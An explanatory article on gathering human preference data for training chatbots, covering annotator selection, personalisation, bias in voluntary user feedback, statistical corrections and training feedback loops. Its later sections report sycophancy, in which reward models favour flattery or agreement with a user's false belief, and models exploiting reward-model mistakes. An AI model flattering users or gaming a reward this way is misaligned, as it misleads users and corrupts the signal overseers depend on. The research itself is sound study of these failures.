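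Looking for dissent can also exaggerate it. Van der Meer and colleagues checked whether the labels collected for each DICES conversation were about as mixed as the full set of labels for that conversation. Towards the end of training, this was true of 64% of conversations when annotators were chosen at random, but only 17% when they were chosen by representation diversity. A pipeline that seeks out minority views also needs a way to estimate how common they are.

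In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) keep people's judgements separate inside the model. Their classifier has one shared network and a small output layer, or head, for each annotator, so it can predict that one person will find a post hateful and another won't. They used two hate speech datasets. One has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, all judged by the same six people. The other has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each judged by at least three of 18 people.

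With about 30% of the judgements, one of the selection rules reached an F1 score of 52.3 for predicting the majority's label, compared with 55.8 for the full data. The separate heads predicted which posts people would disagree about far better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. A selection rule could use these predictions to avoid repeatedly asking the same contested question.

The evidence for choosing which judgements to collect is less convincing. On the Gab posts, Wang and Plank saw no obvious difference between their selection rules and random choice in how well the model predicted the majority's label. On the tweets, random choice led to slightly better predictions of disagreement than the rule they recommend.

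Both methods train classifiers, and both were tested by replaying labels that people had already given. A classifier can estimate that 70% of people would call a response safe and leave the decision to someone else, but a chatbot has to write one response. Separate output heads for each annotator don't settle what to write for a new user, because no head was trained on that user's labels. The model first needs some information about that person.

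### Learning one person's preferences

Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning, infers a user's preferences from a few comparisons. An encoder network turns the user's answers into a short list of numbers and estimates the uncertainty of each. The reward model uses this list as an extra input when scoring a response. Because people who answer alike get similar lists, the model can apply what it has learned from earlier users to a new user.

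To test the method on language models, Poddar and colleagues created two simulated users from the ratings in UltraFeedback. One always preferred the more helpful response, and the other always preferred the more honest one. Given two to eight answers from a user, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B predicted that user's other choices 76% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. The test favored the method because the researchers removed the comparisons on which the two users agreed, and a model that scores responses the same way for every user can't do better than guessing on the rest. With four simulated users and a smaller model, accuracy was 61%, compared with 53% for an ordinary reward model.

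The method can also choose its questions by selecting the set of comparisons whose answers have the highest mutual information with the user's list of numbers. This resembles the mutual information rule described earlier, except that the unknown is now the person. Chosen questions matched the performance of random ones with half as many answers, but only in simulated control tasks, where the "users" were programs with preferred destinations. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the technique could also work for language models.

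Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, took that step with a simpler description of each user. They assume that everyone's preferences are made from the same few ingredients in different amounts:

score for this user = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose the two features are warmth and detail. The gentle comments on the poem score 2 for warmth and 1 for detail, and the blunt ones score 0 and 2. For a user with weights of 1 for warmth and 0.2 for detail, the gentle comments score 2.2 in total and the blunt ones 0.4, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an 86% chance that the user chooses the gentle ones. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 1, the totals are 0 and 2, and the chance is 12%. In the real system, a network learns the features from many users' choices. In one test, about six features were enough,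 so the system only had to estimate about six weights from a new user's answers.

After each answer, the program updates the user's weights and chooses the next question with a score much like ActiveDPO's, but computed over those few weights rather than the language model's many parameters. A language model writes two responses that differ in the direction in which the user's weights are most uncertain, so the program doesn't have to search a pool for a suitable question. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

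Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their system on 28 volunteers, who each judged 30 pairs of responses. The system learned each person's weights from the first 15 judgments. The other 15 pairs each contained a default response from GPT-4o and a version tailored to that person. The volunteers weren't told about this change. They preferred the tailored response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

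That is an encouraging result for 15 answers per person, especially since the features came entirely from simulated users with simple traits, such as a taste for long or short responses. But comparing tailored responses with the default response is a weak test of personal fit, because some of the changes may have been improvements that most people would like. Showing volunteers responses tailored to someone else would help separate the two. The study also didn't compare chosen questions with random ones, so the evidence for the reduction from 40 questions to 15 still comes from simulated users.

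Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method worked better than using people's own descriptions of what they want. PRISM's participants had written instructions for how they wanted a model to behave, and responses based on these instructions beat untailored ones 62% of the time. The method reached 77% with five answers from a user and 80% with ten. A language model played the users and judged the responses, so the gap may be different for real people.

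*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) found direct evidence that people struggle to describe their own preferences. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The interviews covered which articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people about invented examples, asked others yes-or-no questions, and asked a third group open-ended questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and for the articles, some groups labelled existing examples. The study had 388 paid participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

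The study measured success by the probability that GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer. Yes-or-no questions produced better predictions than the written paragraphs in every setting, although the study was too small to confirm the difference in the setting about stealing bread. Other kinds of question sometimes did worse than the paragraphs. For the articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than labelling existing examples, whether the examples were picked at random or spread across topics. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

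For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. The difference may be due to chance, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Concrete questions can bring out preferences that people don't think to mention, or that they describe wrongly.

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the participants. They had GPT-4 play invented people with their own hobbies, careers and opinions. It imitated real participants well on articles and email addresses, but not on the moral question about stealing bread. Newer models may do better, but the result is still a reason for caution about the simulated users in this field, because a wrong guess about someone's values matters most on moral questions.

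Li and colleagues put the interview into GPT-4's prompt, and Shenfeld and colleagues steer the model's responses as it writes them. Neither system fine-tunes the language model for each user, so one person's answers shape only that person's responses unless the company later trains on them.

### What each approach costs, and whom it misses

Choosing annotators by reliability adds little to the cost of ordinary RLHF. A project collects the same kind of answers, records who gave them, and pays for enough early answers to estimate each annotator's reliability. But this method can disadvantage people with unusual values, whom the algorithm may misclassify as careless.

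Recording the full range of judgements takes many more answers. Even after the 38% saving on DICES, van der Meer and colleagues' classifier used about 45 judgements per conversation. A pipeline like Asghari's uses one answer per prompt, so the same number of answers would cover about 45 times as many prompts. The annotators also have to be identifiable and stay available, as Wang and Plank note, and it is unclear whether a model that predicts their disagreements well would also predict those of a different group. If a minority has no members among the annotators, its judgements will be missing from the data, however carefully an algorithm chooses which annotators to ask.

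Personal questions shift the work to users. If each question takes half a minute, 15 questions take seven and a half minutes, and a million users would spend 125,000 hours answering them. The questions also put users' privacy at risk. Li and colleagues warn that a little information about someone can be enough to predict much more, so an interview about reading habits might reveal things the user never meant to share.

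A short list of features will also fit some people badly. If the features cover length, formality and warmth, no set of weights can represent a user who cares most that recipes follow religious dietary rules. This user could answer every question honestly and still get recipes that break those rules. Users are more likely to express such a preference in an open-ended interview, where they can bring it up themselves.

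Some disagreements can't be settled by tailoring answers to each user. A model can safely adapt its tone and length, but not the facts. If it fitted answers to users' party identity, neighbours could get different accounts of the same event. A company also needs one policy on dangerous requests, because a response may harm people other than the user who asked for it. For such decisions, someone still has to choose how much weight to give the minority view.

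Users who skip the questions get the least from personalisation. In Shenfeld and colleagues' system, a user who has given no answers has a weight of zero on every feature, which gives the program no basis for changing a default response already shaped by other people's preferences.

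## Whose preferences are recorded when users answer only if they wish?

Unlike paid annotators, ordinary users ignore most requests for feedback. On Meta's chatbots, they give a Love reaction to only about 0.1% of messages. If the users who respond want the same things as those who don't, the company only has to wait longer for enough answers. Otherwise, it trains its model on the preferences of an unusual group.

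Suppose a chatbot shows the same comparison to 1,000 users. Of these, 800 prefer response A, and 1% of them reply. The other 200 prefer response B, and 10% of them reply. B then gets 20 of the 28 votes, or 71%, although only 20% of the users prefer it.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct the estimate. With a million users, the company would record 8,000 votes for A and 20,000 for B. The margin of error would shrink from about 17 percentage points to about half a point, but the estimate would stay at the same wrong figure.

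The effect on a reward model follows from a short formula:

recorded odds of B = true odds of B × (response rate of those who prefer B / response rate of those who prefer A)

The recorded odds in favour of B are therefore 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. The true gap is 1.39 in favour of A, the tenfold difference in response rates moves it 2.30 towards B, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.92 in favour of B. A wins the vote here only if its supporters outnumber B's by more than ten to one.

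### Two selections that multiply

Before any user can reply, the pipeline has to decide which examples to show. The chance that an example enters the record is therefore a product:

P(recorded) = P(shown) × P(the user replies, if shown)

Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of conversations about coding and personal problems. A selection rule puts comparisons into 30% of the coding conversations and 10% of the personal ones, and users answer 6% of the coding comparisons and 2% of the personal ones. The training data therefore includes answers from 1.8% of the coding conversations and 0.2% of the personal ones, a ninefold difference that results from a threefold difference at each step.

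Users who answer only if they wish decide whether to reply after reading the responses, and their decision can depend on which response they like. The recorded answers can then misrepresent how many users prefer each response. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". A selection rule doesn't cause this problem, because it scores a comparison before anyone has answered it. Asking more questions about code changes how much the reward model learns about code, but not how many people prefer each response in a given comparison. A flexible reward model can still get code and other subjects right if it has enough answers about each.

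Ensemble disagreement does not reveal this distortion. After enough votes in the example, every reward model in the ensemble will predict that about 71% of people prefer B, so the rule will select other comparisons instead. The predictions are accurate for people who reply, but nothing in the data distinguishes those people from everyone else.

### When Meta's users react

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of user feedback in a deployed chatbot. It covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained these versions, starting from Llama 3.1, to hold conversations that people want to continue.

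The team selects examples from millions of conversations. Its program removes unsafe and private material, discards prompts that are close in meaning to others, and then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample comes from the first turn of a conversation and no single character supplies more than 3%. Annotators judge responses from this sample and from internal tests.

One selection rule skewed the mix of topics before any user had reacted. A common way to find hard prompts for reinforcement learning is to take those whose responses get the lowest average reward. The reward model scored long conversations low for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so this rule over-represented role play and romantic conversations by a factor of four. The team instead chose the prompts whose responses varied most in score.

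Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict how users would react to a response. The possible reactions were continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a Love emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written comments. These reactions depended on much more than the quality of the response:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question early in a conversation and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end. The model trained on thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.
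- Many thumbs-ups came as the conversation was closing, when flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. A model that learns from them can come to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation. A model could predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the response.
- The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

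Nie and colleagues don't report the size of each effect, but they considered the reactions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They use predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses, and the next model is trained to imitate the best ones. Ranking limits the damage because it can only choose among a few responses that existing models have already written, whereas reinforcement learning would keep changing the model towards whatever raised the predicted number of thumbs-ups. The main reward comes from a model trained on the judgements of trained annotators.

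The reward model scored version 12's responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal tests. In a seven-day trial, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, but usage per person fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the user traffic in the reward model's training data. It therefore now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

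A company can avoid the problem of non-response by assigning users to the old or new model at random and measuring what all of them do, so nobody has to press a feedback button. But this measures use, and people can use a chatbot more without being better served by it.

One of the two measures also introduces its own selection bias, because it averages only over people who used the characters during the trial. Suppose half of the users send ten messages each and the other half send two, for an average of six. If a new model drives away everyone in the second half, the average rises to ten, though no one likes the new model better. The other measure, based on the share of people who use the characters on a given day, would fall.

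### Who presses ChatGPT's feedback buttons

Meta's account shows when users react, but not who they are. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had rated a regenerated response against the original, and 29% had written comments.

These figures aren't response rates for ChatGPT users in general, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback. They recruited through social media, AI forums and a screening survey on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They state that the sample doesn't represent any wider group. More than three quarters of the participants were under 35, and 63% were men.

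Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Use of each type of feedback was otherwise fairly even across demographic groups, although written comments varied by region. Among the 78 participants who had used none of the feedback features, the most common reason was that they didn't know the features existed.

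Frequent users would dominate the record even if everyone gave feedback at the same rate. Someone who has 30 conversations a month has 30 times as many chances to vote as someone who has one. Unless the company limits how many votes it uses from each person, the frequent user's preferences would count 30 times as much on average.

The buttons also narrow what people report. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how the model handled their task, or report a fault. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common listed motive, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful output when it launched ChatGPT. A company that counted comments would therefore find many bug reports and few ethical objections, and could wrongly conclude that its users had no such objections.

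### Why the volunteers' answers are still worth having

Because user feedback is distorted in so many ways, a company might want to replace its users with simulated labellers, which always reply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested what a company would lose by doing this. They searched real English conversations for messages in which a user complained about a response or corrected it. A language model then revised each response once with the user's message and once without it.

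A judge model checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 89% of cases with the user's message and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the test was whether the revision did what the user had asked, and only one version was written with access to the request. The judge also agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers had planted, because they knew the right correction and the human annotators largely agreed with the judge. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted errors without help, about 90% when told only that something was wrong, and 96% when told how to fix them.

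Model judges often failed to recognise the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real conversations in which only the revision based on the user's message had fixed the problem, and asked the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better overall. It chose the right one in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's, and it tended to favour changes of style over corrections of content. A simulated labeller with this weakness would miss errors that a real user had pointed out.

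For errors like these, it hardly matters that the people who complain are unusual. One user's report that a piece of code crashes is just as useful when the other 999 say nothing. But who complains matters a great deal for questions of taste, where the company needs to know how many people agree. The researchers' filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applying to every user who asked the same question. One complaint that didn't apply to everyone came from a user who had requested a pasta recipe and then explained that it should be vegan. Discarding such messages stops a model from giving everybody vegan recipes, but it also removes evidence of what particular groups want.

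### Dividing by the response rate

The standard correction weights each answer by 1 divided by the response rate of the people who gave it. In the example, each vote for A counts as 100 and each vote for B as 10, which gives the correct totals of 800 and 200.

Weighting makes the result less precise, because eight people now represent 800. The 28 weighted votes carry about as much information as 12 unweighted ones, and the 95% confidence interval for A's share is roughly 64% to 90%. If a group never replies, weighting can't recover its preferences, because there are no votes to multiply.

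A more serious obstacle is that the company doesn't know the two response rates. It knows that it asked 1,000 people and received 28 votes, an overall rate of 2.8%. Dividing every vote by 2.8% leaves B with 71%. To calculate the separate rates, the company would have to know which response the silent users preferred, which is what it is trying to find out. Every row of this table fits the record exactly:

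| Users who prefer A | Their response rate | Response rate of those who prefer B | Expected votes for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 8 and 20 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% | 8 and 20 |
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8 and 20 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.5% | 8 and 20 |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) makes this point about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which provide only two counts for three unknowns. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a deployed system where the share of satisfactory responses was 34% based on the ratings alone and 83% after a correction. The 83% is also an estimate, taken from an earlier document that Morandi co-wrote.

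One study tested ways to correct for the bias in voluntary ratings using UltraFeedback responses that GPT-4 had already scored, so the true share of satisfactory responses was known. It counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which covered 62.5% of the responses. The study grouped the prompts into 18 topics and simulated users who rated only some of the responses. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, and how often users rated responses also varied by topic.

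Based on the raw ratings, an estimated 26% of responses were satisfactory. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because dissatisfied users still replied more often within each topic. The best method added the assumptions that satisfied users use the rating buttons about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with a wide margin around both figures. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation.

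The simulation suited these assumptions well because its satisfied users responded at an average rate of 7%, the rate the method assumed. When satisfied and dissatisfied users replied equally often, assuming a difference made the estimate less accurate. The method missed the true value by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw ratings.

For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the two rates from the observed numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, assuming that about half of the responses are satisfactory. If we treat votes for A in the example as thumbs-ups, this gives rates of 1.6% and 4%, as in the second row of the table. Those rates imply that 50% of users are satisfied, which is what we assumed at the start. They argue that the wide margins keep the method from being circular. The margins do make the result suitably uncertain, but its centre still depends on the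 initial guess. The method is better suited to tracking change, because a shift in the ratings reflects a shift in quality if response rates stay the same from one version of a model to the next.

Assumptions about which users give feedback don't transfer safely between products. The Cisco researchers expect dissatisfied users to reply more often, while many of the thumbs-ups in Meta's data came from people who were happily saying goodbye.

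### What silence means

Companies can also learn from actions that users take for their own purposes, such as copying a response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties with this. Someone who doesn't copy a response may still like it. The chance of copying also depends on the kind of response, since people often copy a useful fact but rarely a friendly remark.

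Their method, ImplicitRM, divides users into four groups according to whether they like the response and whether they are inclined to act on it. Only users who like the response and are inclined to act will copy it. The other three groups look the same in the record. Let p be the probability that the user likes the response, and t the probability that a user who likes it copies it. The probability that a user who hasn't copied it nevertheless likes it is then

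p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose 80% of users like a response, and users who dislike it never copy it. If 90% of those who like it copy it, a user who hasn't copied it has a 29% chance of liking it. If only 5% of those who like it copy it, the chance is 79%, so not copying is almost no evidence of dislike.

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model, one to predict p and one to predict t. It uses their current predictions to divide each uncopied response between "liked" and "disliked", trains both networks on the result, and repeats. The researchers tested it on three datasets with known ratings by hiding most of them and simulating users who sometimes acted on responses they liked. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each method's predictions explained, where 1 is perfect.

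| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse response-rate weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting did badly because it still treated silence as dislike. ImplicitRM's lead over the best alternative was much smaller than its lead over these two simple methods. Language models trained with its reward model also scored higher on three safety tests judged by another language model.

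Wang and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased if its estimates of group membership are correct. The data can't guarantee that they are, because copies reveal only the product of p and t. If 8% of users copy a response, it could be that 80% like it and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. The equations treat the two networks identically, so swapping their predictions would fit the data equally well. Other information, such as a starting model that already predicts preferences, is needed to determine which network describes what people like. The researchers also assume that copying always means approval, but a user may copy a bad answer to show a friend how bad it is.

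Another response to unreliable feedback is to discard some of it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) collects votes from users who see two responses side by side, estimates how attentive each user is, and filters out casual votes. This improved the data for DPO, but it adds another selection after the pipeline chooses what to ask and the user chooses whether to answer. Suppose the 20 people who voted for B care strongly and read closely, while half of the 8 who voted for A clicked quickly. Removing the quick votes leaves 4 for A and 20 for B, which raises B's share from 71% to 83%. The remaining votes may represent what users want less accurately, even if they better reflect what each voter thinks.

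The method also assumes that a person is equally attentive to every prompt. *Users as Annotators* suggests relaxing this assumption, since people may skim long answers but check short factual ones carefully. It also proposes rewarding attentive users with points or badges. These rewards could bring in new voters, but they would probably be people who like collecting points.

### Correcting for the algorithm's own choices

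The selection made by an algorithm is easier to correct than the selection made by users, because the company can record the probability with which its program picked each example. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this purpose. Suppose a program picks M examples, one after another, from a pool of N. If it gave the m-th example it picked a probability q of being next, that example's weight is

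1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

When 100 examples are picked at random from a pool of 1,000, each has a weight of 1. If the first example picked was five times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, its weight falls to 0.28, and if it was half as likely, its weight rises to 1.9. The weighted average error of a fixed model on the chosen examples then equals, on average, its error on the whole population.

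The weights work only if every example has some chance of being selected. Many selection rules always take the highest-scoring example, which gives all the others a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, or turning the scores into probabilities so that high-scoring examples are more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be.

Choosing at random a tenth of the time satisfies the condition but makes the weights very uneven. In the pool of 1,000, the first example picked gets a weight of about 0.1 if it is the one the rule scores highest and 9.1 if it is any other. Over 100 picks, the ten or so random ones carry about 95% of the total weight. The correction is valid, but it makes little use of the other 90, which the company also paid for. Spreading the probabilities more evenly avoids such extreme weights, but it means asking fewer of the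 questions that the rule scores highest.

Even with sensible weights, correcting the training data may not produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights helped simple models such as linear regression, but made little difference to neural networks or even harmed them. The mix of examples matters a lot when fitting a straight line, because every point affects the whole line, whereas a large network can fit one region without changing its fit in another. They also argued that active learning's preference for difficult examples partly offsets a network's tendency to overfit, so removing the bias also removes this benefit.

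In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation with a kind of neural network that overfits less. If overfitting was the reason, the weights should have helped. The weights removed the bias from estimates of the network's error, as intended, but training with them made no difference to its predictions. The researchers suspect that the random variation the weights add offsets the benefit of removing the bias.

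Both papers used much smaller models than today's language models, so the result may not carry over exactly. For now, there is a stronger case for using the weights to measure a model than to train one. The weights also don't correct for users choosing whether to answer. To correct for that as well as for its own choice of examples, a company would have to divide by both the probability of showing an example and the probability of a reply, and it knows only the first.

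### Keeping a random share as a check

A company can instead set aside a share of its questions, choose them at random, and never train on the answers. The answers show how well the model does on ordinary prompts, including those the selection rule would have skipped. But choosing questions at random doesn't correct for users who don't answer. In the example, the company could have picked the comparison and all 1,000 users at random and still recorded 71% for B.

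The check therefore also needs randomly chosen users, and nearly all of them must answer. Suppose the company picks 100 of the 1,000 at random and pays them to reply. About 80 will prefer A, with a margin of error of eight points. These 100 answers are a better guide than 28,000 volunteered votes. If only half reply, and 40 of those 50 prefer A, the true share among the 100 could be from 40% to 90%, depending on what the other 50 prefer.

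A complete random sample also provides the response rates needed for weighting. Once the company knows that about 80% of users prefer A, it can calculate from the 8 and 20 volunteered votes that about 1% of users who prefer A vote, compared with about 10% of those who prefer B. It can then apply these rates to similar comparisons that have only volunteered votes. Meta's experience suggests that rates measured for image generation wouldn't hold for romantic role play, so each type of use needs its own sample. A thousand answers give a margin of error of about three points overall, but about 14 points for each type of use if they are divided equally among 20 types.

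Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a similar check, using a small set of interactions whose quality people have already judged. If the judges are paid annotators, their verdicts may differ from the users' ratings because the users who replied are unusual or because annotators and users want different things. Only answers from a random sample of users can distinguish between these explanations.

Individual judgements are also noisy. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged each comparison. Training a reward model on these judgements left its agreement with a randomly chosen annotator at 59% to 60%, but raised its accuracy from 67% to 71% on comparisons where all three annotators agreed. A check with one answer per comparison can therefore miss a real improvement. Keeping only the unanimous comparisons makes improvement easier to see, but it removes every case where a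 minority disagreed. A company that wants to know whose preferences it is missing has to keep the split votes too.

Even if every user replied, the sample would cover only current users. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that a person has to use ChatGPT before they can rate it. People who gave up on a chatbot because of its answers no longer see the rating buttons, so a company that wants their opinion has to seek them out.

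## How does training on users' answers amplify a preference?

A company that trains on its users' answers usually does so more than once, and each new version of the model writes the responses that users judge next. The cycle has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt.
2. A user picks the one they prefer.
3. Training makes responses like that one more likely.
4. The updated model writes the next responses, so users see more of what earlier users picked.

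Over enough rounds, training on users' answers can push a model to an extreme even when every user replies and only a small majority shares the preference. A biased record of preferences makes the outcome worse.

### From 20% to 93% in twenty rounds

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's responses include a compliment to the user, and a response with a compliment beats one without it 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 1, the exp(score/β) factor described earlier means that one round of RLHF or DPO multiplies the odds of a compliment by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. If the company then makes the new model the reference for the next round, the odds multiply again:

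odds after n rounds = 0.25 × (0.55/0.45)ⁿ

| Round | Odds of a compliment | Share of responses with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 65% |
| 20 | 13.8 | 93% |

Users' preferences stay the same throughout. After round twenty, users would still choose the plain response 45% of the time, but the model writes one only 7% of the time.

Regularisation can stop this if the reference model stays fixed. When every round penalises divergence from the original chatbot, the share rises to 23% in the first round and stays there, because each later round multiplies the same starting odds by the same 1.22. If the reference is instead updated to the previous round's model, the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change. Ten such rounds with β at 1 have the same effect as a single round with β at 0.1.

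A pipeline can also skip the scores and train the model to imitate the responses that people picked. Amplification is then slower when people choose between two responses, because a choice affects the share of compliments only if exactly one of the two contains a compliment. In the example, the share reaches 40% after ten rounds and 64% after twenty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proved that offering more responses per choice speeds up amplification. With a very large number of responses, the odds of a compliment again multiply by 1.22 per round.

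### Restarting from the original model

Experiments suggest that the starting point of each training round affects whether a trait grows. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. They then ran further rounds of DPO, treating the latest version's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the last version, the trait often grew, in some runs until it reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait grew under only one combination of settings, and it stopped growing after the second round.

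The experiment involved no users, and its rule that the latest model always wins is much stronger than a 55% preference. It shows what continual training can do when feedback consistently pushes in one direction, but it doesn't show how fast a real chatbot would change.

Roe and colleagues also trained models to imitate their predecessors' output without anyone choosing among the responses. The trait usually persisted or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents, and growth generally came with less coherent text. Training on its own writing therefore doesn't reliably make a model more extreme, and the cycle also requires a choice that favours one kind of response.

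Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, using a much larger reward model in place of people. The most robust method restarted every round from the model as it was before RLHF and trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far. When each round continued from the previous round's model, a model that had learned to exploit an early reward model's mistakes mostly failed to recover, even though later reward models were better. However, restarting limits how far the model can improve over many rounds.

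Fresh human data is the other main brake. Suppose half of the text in every round comes from a fixed collection in which 20% of responses contain a compliment, and the other half consists of responses that users picked from a large number of options. The share of compliments then settles at 24%. If only a tenth of the text comes from the fixed collection, it settles at 62%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a general limit for models that label part of their own training data:

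total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Here δ is the most that one round of training adds to the bias in its data, m is the number of new examples that people label, and k is the number that the model labels. If a round adds at most two percentage points and people label one new example in ten, the total added bias cannot exceed 20 points.

### When users' tastes follow the model

The calculation assumes that users' preferences never change, but people may come to like what they see often. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the subject they were writing about. In their mathematical model, users' tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards the chatbot's average output after every round.

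Even a small change of this kind speeds up the amplification. If the preference for compliments rose from 55% to 60% after round ten, the odds would multiply by 1.5 per round instead of 1.22, and the share would reach 93% at round 15 instead of round 20.

Wei and colleagues proved that when a company trains only on responses its users picked, the system can settle on any single type of response that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' tastes. Which type it settles on depends on the starting point and may not be what users would have chosen at the outset. If training also includes enough fresh data from a fixed source, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. An earlier analysis that assumed fixed preferences, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), found that training on chosen outputs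 raises the average reward while its variance collapses, so users get more of what they picked and less variety.

The assumption that people come to like what they see often is the weakest part of the newer model. People also get tired of things, and a compliment that pleases someone the first time may irritate them the fiftieth. If users' tastes moved away from the language model's output, the cycle would slow or reverse, provided the company kept collecting answers.

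Researchers call the general problem performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data used to train its successors. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a model as performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces would leave it unchanged. A stable model may not be the best one. A chatbot that compliments everyone is stable because users never see a plain response they could choose, but it may serve nearly half of them badly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard proofs that repeated retraining leads to a stable model apply only when changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data.

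Recommendation systems have the same problem, because people can click only on what the system shows them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) found in a theoretical analysis that a perfectly accurate system often drives users' interests to an extreme quickly, because it immediately shows them more of what they already like. The best remedies it found were showing some items at random and steadily adding new ones.

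### A preference for agreement

Compliments are a mild example of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a more serious form, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

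They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger values of N produced more agreement on the questions where agreement scored higher, and more corrections on the others. Training and sampling against a reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on whether correction or agreement scores higher.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias towards responses that confirm the user's beliefs is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. A user with a misconception will tend to prefer the response that confirms it, whereas a paid annotator may not share the misconception. If the suspicion is correct, users' ratings have a built-in disadvantage compared with annotators' judgements, even if every user replies.

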